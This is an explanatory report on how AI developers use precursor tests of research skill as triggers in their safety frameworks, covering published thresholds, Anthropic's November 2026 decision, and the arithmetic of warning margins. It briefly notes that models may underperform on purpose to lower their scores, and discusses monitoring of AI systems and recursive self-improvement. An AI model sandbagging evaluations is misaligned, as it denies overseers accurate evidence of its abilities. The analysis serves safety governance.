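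Even if five models reached the target and the precursor had given warning of all five, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it was below 5% would take 59 such models without a miss, and models from the same company are too similar to count as fully independent cases. Developers can't wait for that many models to reach open-ended discovery, but they could publish their thresholds and waiting periods before testing the next model, so that each release adds a fair test.

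## Precursor tests as triggers in safety policies

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic publish thresholds for AI research ability and say what they plan to do when a model reaches one. Most of these thresholds describe the ability the companies worry about. Tests of research skill serve as evidence that a model has that ability or is close to it.

### The thresholds at three companies

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "early warning evaluations". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

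| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability named | AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team improving AI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | AI that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or a doubled pace of AI progress that automation plausibly helped to cause |
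| Evidence | Early warning tests, including RE-Bench in 2025 | Automated tests, including MLE-bench and PaperBench in 2025, and expert judgement | No fixed tests; capability trends, forecasts and judgement |
| Alert level | Flags a level that a model may reach before the next tests | Scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level | None below the threshold itself |
| Timing | No fixed interval | Before major releases | A risk report every three to six months, with extra reports for much riskier models |
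| Response | A response plan, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development | Security research, close monitoring of AI development, alignment tests, external review |

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' progress in one. In its example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

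When it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security against well-resourced states and controls that even a chief executive couldn't bypass. Anthropic won't commit to following these recommendations if other developers don't, because it thinks the least careful developers would then set the pace of AI development.

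### Discovery outside AI research

None of the three companies has a threshold for scientific discovery in general. Anthropic comes closest, because its research threshold also lists energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now, the company tests only AI research, where it thinks models are probably strongest and their ability is easier to assess.

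OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science" (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). But the four risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so an AI could solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, without reaching any of them.

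One of Anthropic's weapons thresholds describes a kind of discovery. It applies to AI that could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The goal is fixed, but the work runs from design to testing and use, so it requires much of the same judgement as open-ended discovery.

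### How Anthropic met its threshold in November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale changed. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this decision on its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in its current models.

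The day before, Anthropic had published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company judged that the model itself didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this, and didn't seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Both statements can be true, because the policy allows the company to act on a doubling it expects.

Anthropic says much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", so it makes sense to act on expectations. A benchmark score measures a finished model, months after the research that produced it. If a company waits for several such scores to confirm that research has sped up, it may already be working at the faster pace.

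No test of replication, hypotheses or experiment design triggered the decision, as far as Anthropic has explained it. The company concluded that AI progress would speed up enough to warrant the decision while people were still doing work that AI couldn't take over. Precursor skills may have helped cause the speed-up, but a developer that waited for AI to pass a test of independent research would have acted later.

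A forecast gives earlier notice than a measurement but is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its redactions kept METR from describing the company's forecasts for future models. METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold, in which case the decision came almost four months late. If the doubling instead happens next spring, the decision will have given several months' notice.

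It is also unclear how much the decision requires. Anthropic must have an outsider review a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. In November the company had met the threshold but had not identified a model that crossed it. The company said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy's measures for this threshold don't include a pause, though Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Pausing general release doesn't by itself stop a company from using new models in its own research, which is what the threshold concerns.

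### The assumption that warnings come first

Using a precursor as a trigger assumes that models will show the skill in tests well before they have the dangerous ability, and that abilities grow smoothly enough for a score below the threshold to mean that some time remains. In 2024 Anthropic said that it couldn't confidently predict how far its models were from a threshold, but it considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, however, lists the possibility that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale in its analysis of misaligned AI.

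A trigger can also fail because the precursor arrives long before the target. Anthropic's 2024 autonomy tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. By February 2026, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon had passed eight hours, yet in November even Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. A developer that had treated an eight-hour horizon as a twelve-month warning of full replacement would probably have raised a false alarm.

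A step closer to the target might give a better warning, but it can be hard to tell when a model has reached that step. From March 2025, Anthropic had a separate threshold for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that ruling out this capability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. The current policy has no such threshold, although Anthropic suggests earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

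Deciding that a model is still safe also requires good evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

OpenAI's Critical level has a different problem. One way to reach it is to build a "superhuman research-scientist", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator but which is already the ability the company needs warning of. The online post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that the company hasn't explained how this ability would differ from the narrow superhuman skills that models already have. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't write an acceptable follow-up paper might count as a superhuman research-scientist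 under some readings of the term but not others.

### What shortens the warning

Even if a precursor comes first, a developer may discover it late, because much of the warning time can pass between tests. Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter interval gave evaluators less time to draw out a model's full ability. At the current doubling time of about four months, a time horizon grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. A model could score comfortably below an alert level and its successor well above it at the next test.

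Outsiders get even less warning about strong unreleased models. Anthropic has 30 days to publish a risk analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment. It may make that determination some time after its researchers start using the model. By comparison, OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof eight days after OpenAI began training the underlying model.

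Weak elicitation also reduces warning time. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had left basic techniques out of some of its tests, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. If weak elicitation makes a time horizon look half as long as it is, the developer loses one doubling time of warning. If the horizon looks a quarter as long, the developer loses two, or about eight months at the current pace.

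According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, the company's best task-based research tests have already saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently. Models may also underperform on purpose, which would make their scores misleadingly low.

### How far below the danger level to set an alert

A developer can allow for delays by setting its alert below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose time horizons double every *D* months and the safeguards take *R* months to prepare. The horizon will double *R*/*D* times during the preparation, so the developer must set the alert below the danger level by a factor of

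2^(*R*/*D*)

If preparation takes 12 months and horizons double every four months, they will double three times, growing by a factor of 8. With the older doubling time of seven months, they will grow by a factor of about 3.3.

| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8 |
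| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 4,096 |

For example, a developer might decide that a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, is dangerous. If the developer needs 12 months to respond, it should set the alert at 20 hours if horizons double every four months, or at about 49 hours if they double every seven. On the four-month trend, models would have passed 20 hours around May 2026.

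The developer must also allow for the time between tests, since a model could pass the alert level the day after one. With tests every six months, it needs 18 months of warning in total, a factor of about 23. That would put the alert at seven hours, a level that models passed between late 2025 and February 2026. Halving the response time to six months would raise the alert back to 20 hours, so preparing safeguards in advance can help as much as improving the tests.

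Measurement is a serious problem for this method. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so it couldn't confirm with much confidence that a model had reached the 20-hour alert level. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the lower end, which exceeds the eightfold safety margin.

### When the margin fails

The formula holds only if the doubling time stays the same after the alert. A developer that had set a 3.3-fold margin based on the seven-month trend would get only about seven months' notice if horizons then doubled every four months. An eightfold margin set for four-month doublings would give only six months' notice if the doubling time fell to two months.

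Progress could also keep accelerating. If the first doubling after the alert took four months and each later one took a quarter less time than the one before, three doublings would take 9.3 months and four would take 10.9. The developer would need a margin of five doublings, a factor of 32, to get a full year's notice. If each doubling took half as long as the last, any number of doublings would take less than eight months in total, so no margin could give 12 months' notice.

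This matters most when the target is AI that speeds up AI research, because reaching it shortens the time left. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. That buffer would last almost ten months in the company's example of normal progress, where scale grows ninefold in a year. Its current threshold describes a doubling of the pace of progress, which would cut the buffer to about five months.

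A larger margin doesn't help if the target ability doesn't depend on time horizon. If discovery depends on research judgement, and judgement improves slowly, models could pass a 160-hour time horizon on well-specified tasks and still be unable to choose a worthwhile question. The developer would then get a false alarm. A system with a short horizon could also make a discovery through repeated search, as FunSearch did, if it were given a problem whose solutions are easy to check. In that case the developer would get no warning.

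Anthropic's threshold has a similar weakness because it concerns the company's overall rate of progress. That rate depends on how many copies of a model the company runs, how its staff use them and how much computing power they have. Two companies with the same model could therefore reach the threshold at different times.

### Limits on loss and speed

Some of the newest proposals don't use tests of research skill. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested that companies could each set limits on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they reached a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Kaplan, who helped found Anthropic, supports working on shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

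This approach would remove the need to guess how long safeguards will take, because development would have to wait for them. A company also wouldn't run out of hard tasks, because it can measure loss on every model. But a limit on loss alone would leave the company free to make its agents much stronger through reinforcement learning, and the company would still have to decide which level of loss was dangerous.

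Another approach is to slow progress itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. In the margin calculation, lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven would cut the safety factor for a 12-month response from 8 to 3.3. The limit would have to apply to work inside companies, where acceleration begins, so somebody would need to measure progress there. Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside the companies and have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to host some.

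### Whether imperfect triggers are worth keeping

An unreliable alarm can still be useful if responding to it does little harm. Suppose being unprepared for the target ability would be 50 times as harmful as taking a precaution. If the precaution would prevent that harm, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the target appearing is above 2%. A developer could therefore accept many false alarms when the response is a modest measure such as closer monitoring, but would need much stronger evidence to justify stopping development for a year.

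Companies have already acted without proof that a model had crossed a capability threshold. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out its threshold for entry-level research, it promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model was shown to have crossed the threshold. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it couldn't rule out its Critical level for hacking, after rating earlier models no higher than High. Acting without proof produces more false alarms but reduces the risk of missing a model that has crossed a threshold.

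Published thresholds also make it easier to hold companies to account. Because Anthropic had defined its threshold, METR could check the company's data against it and dispute the result, and investors could see the company's position change within two weeks.

The case against using precursor tests as triggers is that a threshold can reassure people without protecting them. A company may report that its model is below the threshold only because its tests are weak, and it usually decides for itself whether the model has crossed. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. It calls for independent bodies to decide when a model has reached a threshold.

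Companies can also change a commitment when it becomes a burden. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a rule that would have stopped training at a certain threshold unless the company could be sure the AI would be safe. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, notes that the company had always been able to revise its policy, including when competitors made no similar commitments.

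These objections are stronger against using a precursor test as the only reason to stop or continue than against using one to start preparations that a developer would soon need anyway. For example, a developer could tighten security when a model passes a replication test, then require direct tests on open-ended projects before giving the model more control over research. After a false alarm, the developer would have done some security work early. After a low replication score, it would still have to run the direct tests.
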